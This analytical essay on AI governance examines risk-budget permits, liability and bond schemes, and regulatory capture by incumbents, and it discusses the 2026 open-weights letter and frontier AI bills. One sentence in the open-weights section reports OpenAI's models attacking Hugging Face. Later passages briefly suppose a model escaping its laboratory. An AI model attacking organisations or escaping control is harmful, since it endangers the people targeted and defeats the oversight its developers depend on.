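Nobody appears to have proposed a detailed market in shares of catastrophic AI risk. Christoph makes the nearest proposal in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026). He would cap the total computing power available for "high-stakes" training runs in a given period. A regulator would define those runs using compute thresholds and signs of capability. Developers would need permits for the compute they use, and could buy these permits at auction and trade them.

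The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on how safe it is. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and the regulator would turn their findings into a multiplier. If two developers each wanted 40 units of compute, the safer one, with a multiplier of 0.5, would need 20 permits, while the other, with a multiplier of 1.5, would need 60.

If the multipliers were exactly proportional to risk per unit of compute, a cap on these permits would be a risk budget. For example, if an ordinary unit of compute carried a risk of 0.01%, 100 permits would allow a total risk of 1%, however the developers divided them. So Christoph's scheme still requires estimating risk, in order to set the multipliers. A company that persuades its evaluator to reduce its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.5 can use three times as much training compute with the same permits.

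Christoph doesn't discuss how a new company would enter the market. An auction would at least give it a regular chance to buy permits. But a newcomer has no safety record, so a cautious regulator might start it at 1.5 and make it pay three times as much per unit as an incumbent at 0.5. Small developers below the threshold would presumably need no permits, though Christoph admits that larger ones might split up their training runs to stay below it too. He would spend the auction revenue on audits and safety infrastructure in countries that lack them, which could help those countries supervise AI but wouldn't necessarily help a start-up enter.

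He also concedes that "compute is not harm". If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year, a cap of 100 units would allow as much capability after three years as 800 units would have allowed at the start. The authority would have to keep tightening the cap to keep the risk constant. Open weights cause another problem, because a closed model and an open-weight model trained with the same compute can pose very different risks. The multiplier would have to reflect the developer's release plan, and the developer could not be allowed to change that plan later.

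### Permits for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) aims to cut AI companies' energy use and help smaller companies compete with large ones, rather than to reduce catastrophic risk. Bornstein and Bedi would regulate the power used to run models for customers but not the power used for training, because they think a cap on training would be harsh and bad for research. Only companies that use more than a certain amount of computation would take part.

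The companies would receive their allowances free. Each one's allowance is

*O* × *B* × *C*

where *O* is the amount of computation the company performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power each computation should need, and *C* is an adjustment that the authority can raise or lower. Suppose a company performs 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 1 unit of power for each. If it needs only 80 units of power, it can sell the other 20 or save them for later years. A company that needs 120 has to buy 20.

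Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling their surplus allowances. This could help some of them, but large companies can be efficient too. Google, as Bornstein and Bedi note, has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A newcomer also starts with few customers and so gets few allowances. If the authority based allowances on a two-year average of past computation, as the EU does for factory output in their example, a company in its first year might get almost none.

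For a risk budget, the bigger problem is that the formula doesn't fix the total. A fifth company that performs 100 units of computation receives 100 new allowances, and the others keep theirs. The authority could offset this by lowering *B* every time a company arrived, but that would shrink everyone's share.

Their mathematical result doesn't fix the total either. In their model, a company balances better performance against the cost of computation. If *a* is the cost of one computation, *b* is the permit price and *k* describes how performance improves with computation, the company uses

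(*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) without permits, and (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) with them.

The second amount is always smaller. With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, for example, the company halves its use. But the proof takes the permit price as given and covers one company at a time. Eight companies that each used half the old amount would together use as much as four did before. In a market with a fixed number of permits, each new company would push the price up until total use fit within that number.

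### Why risk is hard to trade

Unlike catastrophic risk, sulphur dioxide can be measured in a power plant's chimney, and a ton from one plant is the same as a ton from another. If risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a newcomer assessed at 0.20% might really pose 0.60%, and a reduction assessed at 0.30 percentage points might really be 0.10. To be certain the trade didn't raise total risk, the authority would have to demand a reduction assessed at 1.8 points, which is more than the whole budget. Even if some of the errors cancelled, a ratio of 1.1 or 1.5 would offer little protection.

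A trade can also raise the total risk even when the buyer poses the same risk as the seller. In the earlier example, half of each incumbent's 0.25% comes from a flaw that all four share, so their true total is 0.625%. If one of them closes and sells its share, the total falls only to 0.50%, because the other three still have the flaw. If the buyer poses the same 0.25% but has an entirely different design, the total rises to 0.75%. That is still within the budget, but it is 0.125 percentage points higher than before the trade.

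Attackers who switch models cause a similar problem. If an incumbent closes its anonymous accounts to sell part of its share, and the attackers who used them sign up with a rival, the incumbent's risk falls but society's total risk doesn't. The authority would have to look at all developers' models before it approved the sale.

Pollution has a milder version of this problem. A ton of nitrogen oxides does far more harm in crowded Los Angeles than in rural Wyoming, which is one reason the United States has hundreds of separate offset markets. An AI authority could similarly forbid a developer to offset the risk of an engineered pandemic with better protection against hacking. But it couldn't divide the market by place, and the more markets it created, the fewer sellers each would have.

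### Buying permits to keep rivals out

AI permits would have few sellers. A new refinery can buy an emissions offset from a local factory that doesn't compete with it, but a fifth AI developer would have to buy permits from its direct rivals.

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models what happens when one company is large enough to influence the price of permits. As a seller, it can hold some back to raise the price of the rest, and as a buyer, it can buy fewer to keep the price down. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) extends the analysis to several large companies, which is closer to the situation in frontier AI. Who gets the permits at the start therefore matters, even if everyone can trade afterwards.

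In Hahn's model, the company wants to reduce its own costs. Misiolek and Elder showed in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (1989) that it may also want to raise its rivals' costs by buying more permits than it needs, so that they have to pay more or produce less.

Suppose the leading incumbent earns $500 million a year, but it and the fifth developer would earn $200 million each if the fifth developer entered. The newcomer will pay at most $200 million for the 20 permits it needs, while the incumbent will pay up to $300 million to block it, since that is the profit it would lose. The incumbent's limit is higher because competition would reduce the two developers' combined profit from $500 million to $400 million. The incumbent can therefore outbid an equally good newcomer and leave the permits unused.

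This wouldn't exceed the budget. The incumbents that sold the 20 permits have reduced their risk and nobody is using those permits, so the total falls to 0.8%. Hoarding would harm competition, but it would harm safety only if the excluded newcomer would have been safer than the others. It is also less attractive when there are several incumbents, because one pays for the permits while all of them benefit from having one less rival. But incumbents that received free permits can keep newcomers out more easily by not selling their permits.

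An authority could limit how many permits one company may hold, auction a large share of them every year and let unused permits expire. It could also run sales through an exchange that hides the buyer's identity, so that an incumbent can't refuse to sell to a particular rival. Expiry would also stop developers from saving permits, which Bornstein and Bedi allow but which would be dangerous here. If four developers each saved permits for a 0.05% risk every year for five years, they could together run a risk of 2% in the sixth.

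The airport "use it or lose it" rule against hoarding is a bad model. Airlines must use 80% of their slots to keep them, and some have flown nearly empty planes to do so. A similar rule for AI developers' risk shares would reward incumbents for taking more risk than necessary. The authority should take back unused shares without asking for proof that the holder would have used them, and perhaps pay something for them so that incumbents still gain by becoming safer.

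### Sharing the bill for a catastrophe

Other proposals put a price on risk without giving anyone a fixed share. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Covid-19, for comparison, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He proposes that when a company can't pay the full damages, all the other frontier companies must cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula might estimate that riskiness from a company's compute, model size and AI revenue.

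Friedman hopes that companies would then monitor one another and share safety tools. But a company might become careless because others will pay. His simplest answer is to make the company responsible spend all its own money first, as American insurers must before a state guarantee fund pays. This works poorly for a start-up, which may have little money.

He doesn't discuss what happens when a company joins, but it isn't hard to work out. Suppose a catastrophe leaves $100 billion unpaid and each company has a 0.25% chance a year of causing one. With four equally risky companies, the three that weren't responsible pay $33 billion each. With five, the other four pay $25 billion each, but there is one more company that might cause a catastrophe. For *N* companies with yearly risk *p* and unpaid damages *L*, each company's expected bill for the others is

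(*N* − 1) × *p* × *L*/(*N* − 1) = *pL*

Each company's expected bill is $250 million a year however many companies there are. An equally risky newcomer therefore adds nothing to incumbents' expected bills, even though it raises society's total risk from 1% to about 1.25%. If the newcomer is twice as risky, each incumbent's expected bill rises to $275 million. Shared liability therefore gives incumbents a reason to watch a reckless newcomer but not to care how many ordinary ones arrive.

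### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that investors should carry some of the risk. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond, and the investors' money would sit in a separate fund. The developer would pay them high interest in normal years, but they would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. Part of the interest would depend on an independent safety index, so careful developers would pay less. A government could also require developers to have such a bond before they get a licence.

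The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top for taking the risk. A developer would then pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million of damage. The article predicts that the market will grow, but $500 million is about 0.003% of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

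A sixth company paying the same amount would add $70 million to $100 million of cover without taking anything from the others, but nothing would stop total risk from rising. The effect on incumbents depends on what triggers the payment. The newcomer pays for its own risk if each bond covers only the company that issued it, but every company pays for the newcomer's risk if the bonds pay out when losses across the industry pass a certain level. For example, if a fifth developer raises the yearly chance of a total payout from 1% to 1.25%, and investors want their expected loss plus five times that amount, every developer's interest rate rises from 6% to 7.5%.

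If entry requires a bond, investors effectively decide who may join. They would probably charge an unknown developer more or refuse to lend to it. Because their own money is at stake, they have a good reason to study the developer's safety, but only for disasters after which someone could still collect. They have no financial reason to charge more for the risk that an AI kills everyone, since they would be dead too.

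Neither liability nor bonds can replace a fixed limit, because both let total risk grow as long as companies pay. An authority could still use them alongside a fixed limit. The permits would limit the risk, and the authority could use the price of a developer's bond as a second estimate of how dangerous that developer is.

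## Incumbent advantage and regulatory capture

A fixed risk budget makes permission to build frontier AI scarce, which benefits the companies that already have it. They gain if the authority refuses a fifth developer, or if that developer has to buy its share from them. A rule can help incumbents for several reasons, not all of which justify rejecting it, although critics often call any such gain regulatory capture.

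Suppose a safety audit costs every frontier developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million, so the audit favours the larger company even if nobody intended it to.

A company can also raise its rivals' costs on purpose. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that this can be profitable even when the company's own costs go up. If the audit costs the large company $20 million but drives out a rival whose customers are worth $50 million a year to the large company, it comes out $30 million ahead. It therefore has a reason to campaign for the audit, just as it might have a reason to hoard permits.

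Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms steer regulation towards their own interests and away from the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving it. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift. Most accusations of capture in AI policy show only that somebody would profit. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the $20 million audit is a case of capture only if a cheaper audit or none would have served the public better, and the large company is the reason neither was chosen.

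### Stigler, bootleggers and Baptists

The classic account of capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few producers each have a lot at stake, so they pay for lobbying, while millions of customers each lose too little to bother. Control over who may enter an industry is one of the most valuable things a government can give it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

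Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy. A subsidy attracts new companies, and each company's share shrinks as they join. A risk budget has the same drawback for incumbents if the authority redivides it whenever a new developer arrives. If Stigler is right, incumbents that can't prevent a budget will lobby for one that excludes new developers rather than one that gives every developer an equal share.

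Large incumbents may not get the regulation they want. Stigler noticed that politics gives small companies more influence than they would have in an unregulated market. When the United States rationed oil imports, for example, small refiners received larger quotas relative to their size than big ones did.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added a second group of supporters in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the bans because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban, and the bootleggers gained from it without having to defend it publicly.

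AI policy has obvious candidates for both roles, and one company can play both. An executive may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and also know that her company could easily get a licence.

Bootleggers profit from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, but their profits don't show whether Sunday drinking does harm. Surgeons gain from laws against unlicensed surgery, and those laws are still a good idea. If a firm's gain counted against a rule, it would also count against having no rule, since some firms gain from that too.

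Even an uncaptured regulator can favour incumbents. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a drug regulator that responds to patients' demands. In the model, the regulator approves the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better, because the need for another drug is less urgent. A careful AI authority might similarly be slower to approve the fifth general-purpose model than the first.

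It is more useful to ask whether a rule excludes more newcomers than safety requires. Suppose an authority wants developers to stop 99 out of 100 attackers. It could test each company's safeguards or require five years of experience running frontier models. Both rules might keep out careless developers, but the second also keeps out careful new ones. If incumbents argue for the five-year rule and can't explain what the test would miss, the charge of capture becomes plausible.

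### Where incumbents could capture a risk budget

A risk budget requires several technical decisions that few voters will follow, starting with the total risk allowed. Suppose four incumbents hold permanent shares and together pose a 0.9% risk. Under a 1% ceiling, there is room for a newcomer that poses 0.1%. If the authority lowers the ceiling to 0.9%, the incumbents lose nothing but the newcomer cannot enter. Safety campaigners would also prefer the lower ceiling, which makes this a textbook "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, in which one group supports a rule out of self-interest and another on principle.

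The same incumbents would prefer a looser limit of 2% if they expect their next models to be more dangerous, or if their shares shrink each time a new developer arrives. So an outsider can't detect capture just from whether the industry asked for a higher or lower limit.

Estimates of each company's risk are probably the easiest part of the system to capture, because the authority would depend on developers for data, access and often staff. If a company persuades its evaluator to report a risk of 0.20% when the true figure is 0.25%, and the bias persists, it can run 25% more real risk than its share allows. Getting a share that much larger would take a public fight, but a change in testing methods might go unnoticed. Methods designed around the incumbents' models could also lead evaluators to rate a newcomer's unusual design as dangerous because the usual evidence doesn't exist for it.

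Who picks and pays an evaluator can strongly affect what the evaluator reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

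An AI authority could quite easily copy the random assignment and central payment of inspectors, but few organisations have the skills to test frontier models. Rechecking would be less effective because nobody can measure a 0.25% chance of catastrophe the way they can measure smoke, although a second inspector can repeat a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

If the authority hands out shares according to past risk, companies will also fight over the base year. Suppose it has 0.50 percentage points to divide between two developers. Developer A posed a 0.40% risk in 2025 and 0.10% in 2026, while B posed 0.20% in both years. With 2025 as the base year, A gets 0.33 points and B gets 0.17. With 2026, the figures are reversed. A third developer that reached the frontier in January 2026 would get a share only if 2026 were the base year.

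America's acid rain programme shows that this kind of lobbying doesn't always succeed. It gave power plants most of their allowances based on the fuel they burned from 1985 to 1987, with many special exceptions. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee compared the result with several plausible neutral formulas. They found many attempts to win extra allowances, but the states that mined and burned high-sulphur coal, which had long been powerful in Congress, ended up with fewer than they would have under the neutral formulas.

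The legal definition of a frontier developer can help or hurt newcomers. If the law requires frontier developers to hold shares of the risk limit, a company outside the definition escapes the limit. But if the law allows only frontier developers to train large models, that company can't enter the market. Incumbents would therefore prefer a definition that includes newcomers when it imposes duties and excludes them when it grants rights.

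### How AI companies influence policy

Most direct evidence about capture in AI policy comes from people who work in the field. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how.

The experts worried mainly that industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned companies controlling information, and seven mentioned influence over the media. Seven thought the companies' high status made officials defer to them.

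This list of methods is useful, but it shows how many experts mentioned each one, not how often it works. Seventeen interviews can't show how common capture is. The study also predates the incidents and bills of 2026, which have made AI safety a much bigger political issue.

The study suggests that a loose limit is at least as worrying for a risk budget as barriers to new developers. Control over research and information matters most for risk estimates, because companies know things about their models that nobody else does. A captured budget might admit every newcomer and still fail to limit total risk because everyone's estimates are too low.

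OpenAI's early lobbying partly supports both worries. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, which could have kept out competitors. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. The two requests needn't conflict, since a company could gain from licensing that limits new competitors while facing few rules on its own conduct.

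### What privacy law did to small companies

Other technology markets provide better evidence on how compliance costs affect competition. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. American technology companies had lobbied heavily to weaken it, so it is a poor example of large firms obtaining a rule that suited them.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They used a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how people choose apps to estimate that GDPR would reduce total app use by about a third in the long run.

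The study measures what users lost from having fewer apps, but not what they gained in privacy, so a rule that halves entry could still be worth it. Losing new apps hurt users partly because developers rarely know which app will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, because a newcomer might find a much better way to align its models, and nobody can tell in advance which newcomer that would be.

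The size of the GDPR effect probably doesn't carry over to frontier developers. Many apps come from one person or a small team, and a few thousand euros of legal work can be enough to stop them. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. That could stop a small team from selling a medical chatbot, but it is less than 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The GDPR result is a better guide to what might happen to companies that modify open models than to what might happen to a fifth frontier developer.

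*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measured how the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, affected concentration among the outside technology suppliers that websites use, such as advertising and analytics companies. It tracked more than 27,000 websites before and after the law took effect. A week afterwards, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They mostly kept the biggest ones, so a standard measure of concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

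Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. So a new rule can concentrate a market quickly, and the change can reverse if companies start to think regulators won't enforce the rule.

The website study suggests that customers could entrench AI incumbents without help from the regulator. A hospital that is responsible for the safety of the AI it uses may drop a small supplier and keep a well-known one, even if the small supplier is just as safe. An authority could reduce this effect by publishing its own assessments of new developers. But the study covers companies choosing between cheap and fairly interchangeable tools, and an AI model can be much harder to replace.

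### The open-weights letter

Accusations of self-interest became much louder in July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the company's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

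The letter mainly argues that open weights promote competition by letting many organisations build on advanced models, which lowers prices and spreads the benefits. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It acknowledges that open weights carry distinct risks, but says that access for defenders and outside researchers is a better response than prohibition. It calls on policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

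Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed on the first day. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Amazon and SpaceX.

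Critics quickly argued that Anthropic hadn't signed because its business is selling access to closed models. One wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", The Next Web reported. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found the list of those who hadn't signed more interesting than the list of those who had. Some went further and accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its commercial position, according to PPC Land.

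Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

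He also wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He wanted safety tests to be required before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but not for less capable models from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims about safety. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and wanted tests to settle the question.

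The reply answers the accusation about a ban fairly well. Amodei described a rule that would have helped his company without making anyone safer, and he rejected it. This is some evidence against capture, though it is easy to reject an unpopular ban during a public row.

The measures he does support could also help Anthropic. Fewer chips would slow its Chinese rivals, and limits on distillation would make its models harder to imitate cheaply. Safety tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they might stop more open models than closed ones, because a closed developer can promise to monitor users and fix problems later. None of this makes the measures wrong. The case for the tests depends on whether dangerous models would be released without them, regardless of who proposes them.

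The signatories also have commercial interests. Wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune, and so could the additional computing power the letter requests. The chief executives of Microsoft and the defence contractor Palantir had publicly argued that open models would help control the cost of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Hugging Face hosts open models, and Mistral publishes them.

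Hugging Face said that when OpenAI's models attacked it that month, it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restricted security work, AsiaOne reports. This is good evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more overall, or that early access to closed models couldn't meet the same need.

OpenAI and Google's decision to sign the letter is weak evidence either way. Both still depend on selling closed models, as Axios observed, so they seem to have acted against their interest, but the letter doesn't commit them to publishing anything.

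Neither the letter nor the reply proposes a limit on total risk. Amodei's tests would apply to each model separately, and the letter treats more developers as a benefit but doesn't address how much risk each adds. Under a fixed limit, both sides would have to say whose share of the risk should shrink to allow the next open release.

### Exempting small developers

Lawmakers usually protect newcomers by applying the heaviest duties only to large companies. On July 23, the day before the letter, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced such a bill with four colleagues. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers and counts money over the previous 36 months, including that of a developer's affiliates.

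| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly audit; register; regularly report risks from internal use |
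| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously and report at least every six months |

FRONTIER Act sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not start-ups, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That is true of the heavier duties, but a start-up that trains a large enough model still has to publish reports and disclose incidents.

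The licensed assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like Amodei's proposed tests, these assessments set no limit on society's total risk. Very large developers would also choose and pay their own assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The bill tries to address this with conflict-of-interest rules, and it would let the government revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Assigning assessors at random would be a stronger safeguard.

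Illinois uses yearly revenue instead of spending. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York use the same thresholds.

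Several of the heavier duties in Illinois SB 315 apply only to large developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These developers will need a yearly independent audit, which California and New York don't require. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. If so, they supported duties that apply to them but not to smaller rivals, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep newcomers out.

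The federal draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June also used $500 million in yearly revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The change to spending makes a real difference. Here are four imaginary developers that have all trained a model above 10^26 operations, with the same revenue and spending every year for three years:

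| Developer (illustrative) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $10 billion | $15 billion | Large | Very large |
| Frugal company | $600 million | $300 million | Large | Basic tier |
| Fast-spending start-up | $100 million | $2 billion | Not large | Large |
| Laboratory without a product | None | $5 billion | Not large | Basic tier |

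The federal bill covers start-ups that spend fast, which Illinois does not cover. But neither covers a laboratory without a product, since even the federal test requires revenue as well as spending. This gap is serious because a laboratory can have an accident or lose control of a model without having any customers. It would have to report a model's escape after the fact, but it wouldn't have to publish a plan for preventing one.

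The bill does give the Secretary of Commerce some power over such a laboratory. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could order a frontier developer of any size to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. But the government would first have to know about the danger, and it would know least about the developers exempt from audits.

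### Regulating companies instead of models

The bill's spending test resembles a proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that the law should cover companies based on characteristics of the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or computing, rather than characteristics of the model. They expected such a rule to cover five to ten companies in the United States.

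Their main complaint is about compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was better at mathematics and programming than many larger models but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models like it perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count because it happens after training.

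Training is also hard to define. A company may generate artificial data with one model to train another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or use computation on an experiment that yields nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a legislature would have to decide whether to count each of these, and companies could then arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

A company-wide test avoids many of these problems. It suits a risk budget, whose shares belong to developers rather than models, and it lets a regulator look at dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main purposes of regulation for now is to help society learn what the risks are, and the companies at the frontier know the most about them.

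But spending is also only a proxy for risk, and it becomes a less accurate one as imitation gets cheaper. A company that distils a rival's model can match most of its abilities while spending far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for rules about models and uses alongside a company-based rule. A risk budget would need such rules, because a dangerous model uses as much of the budget as an equally dangerous one that cost more to build.

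The FRONTIER Act combines both tests by counting a company's spending only if it has a model above 10^26 operations. This protects large companies with unremarkable models, but it also reopens the gap that o1-mini revealed. A company could spend $20 billion on many models below that threshold and stay outside the bill.

### Risk outside the count

Exempting small developers makes it easier for them to enter, but they still add to the total risk. Suppose four large developers each use 0.20 percentage points of the 1% budget, and twelve exempt developers each add 0.03. The exempt developers together add 0.36 points, so the real total is about 1.16%. The official total is only 0.80% because it excludes them, so the authority might admit another large developer when the budget has already been exceeded.

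The authority could estimate the exempt risk and subtract it first, as it would subtract risk from abroad. The four large developers would then share the remaining 0.64 points, or 0.16 each. This keeps the total at 1% but reverses the usual worry about entrenchment, because every small company reduces the incumbents' shares. The incumbents could reasonably complain if the exempt companies were also the careless ones. The arrangement might also do little to reduce misuse, since attackers would move to whichever exempt model had the weakest safeguards.

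Open-weight releases make the gap more serious because a small developer's model can spread far beyond its customers. The FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as deployment, so any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report. But the report only has to include risk assessments made under the developer's framework, and only large developers need a framework. A smaller company might therefore publish its weights with a report that contains no assessment of catastrophic risk.

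Rules for frontier developers are also hard to apply to people who modify open models. Both the federal bill and the Illinois law count the computation used in the original training run as well as in later changes. A literal reading might make a student who slightly modifies a very large open model a frontier developer. If a court instead counted only the student's own computation, the rules would exclude almost everyone who modifies models, including people who remove the safeguards.

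Thresholds can also become too low or too high over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these may be ordinary by then, which is a good reason to raise the threshold. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall well below a fixed threshold, just as they could with a cap on training compute.

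The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. This is a sensible protection for start-ups, because the department cannot gradually extend its power to them. It also means that only Congress could bring cheap, dangerous models back under the rules.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December. Like the proposed ban on superintelligence, the bill lapses in January if Congress hasn't passed it. Illinois's law takes effect on January 1 regardless, but the bill would override such state laws if it passed later.

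One federal standard would be cheaper to follow than fifty state ones, which matters most to small companies. It would also give lobbyists a single office to influence, and weak federal rules would then apply everywhere. As a partial safeguard, the bill would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules, but they couldn't replace a weak rule with a stronger one.

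A better way to protect newcomers would be to exempt them from compliance costs while still counting their models' risk toward the total limit. The authority could test every sufficiently capable model at public expense and let small companies use short standard forms. Amodei's proposal comes close to this because its exemption depends on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size, but he doesn't say who should pay for the tests.

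The public cost might be manageable. If a thorough test cost $2 million and small developers released 50 models a year that needed one, testing would cost $100 million a year. The June draft would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $300 million over three years, so the tests would have used up its whole budget. One year of testing would be a large expense for a small agency, but it is about a tenth of what a single company must spend over three years before the FRONTIER Act treats it as large.

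## When competitors agree to limit risk together

Frontier developers could also divide a risk budget among themselves without a government setting one. Suppose the four developers in the running example agree that each will keep its risk to 0.25% a year. Because they would be setting these shares themselves rather than obeying a public authority, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they make and sell, which is highly suspect under competition law. The AI risk figures below are illustrative.

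A limit on risk can easily work as a limit on output. If every million users adds 0.005 percentage points to a developer's risk, a developer with a 0.25% share can serve at most 50 million users. If four companies each promise to stay at 0.25%, they are also promising to serve no more than 50 million users each, and they can all raise their prices.

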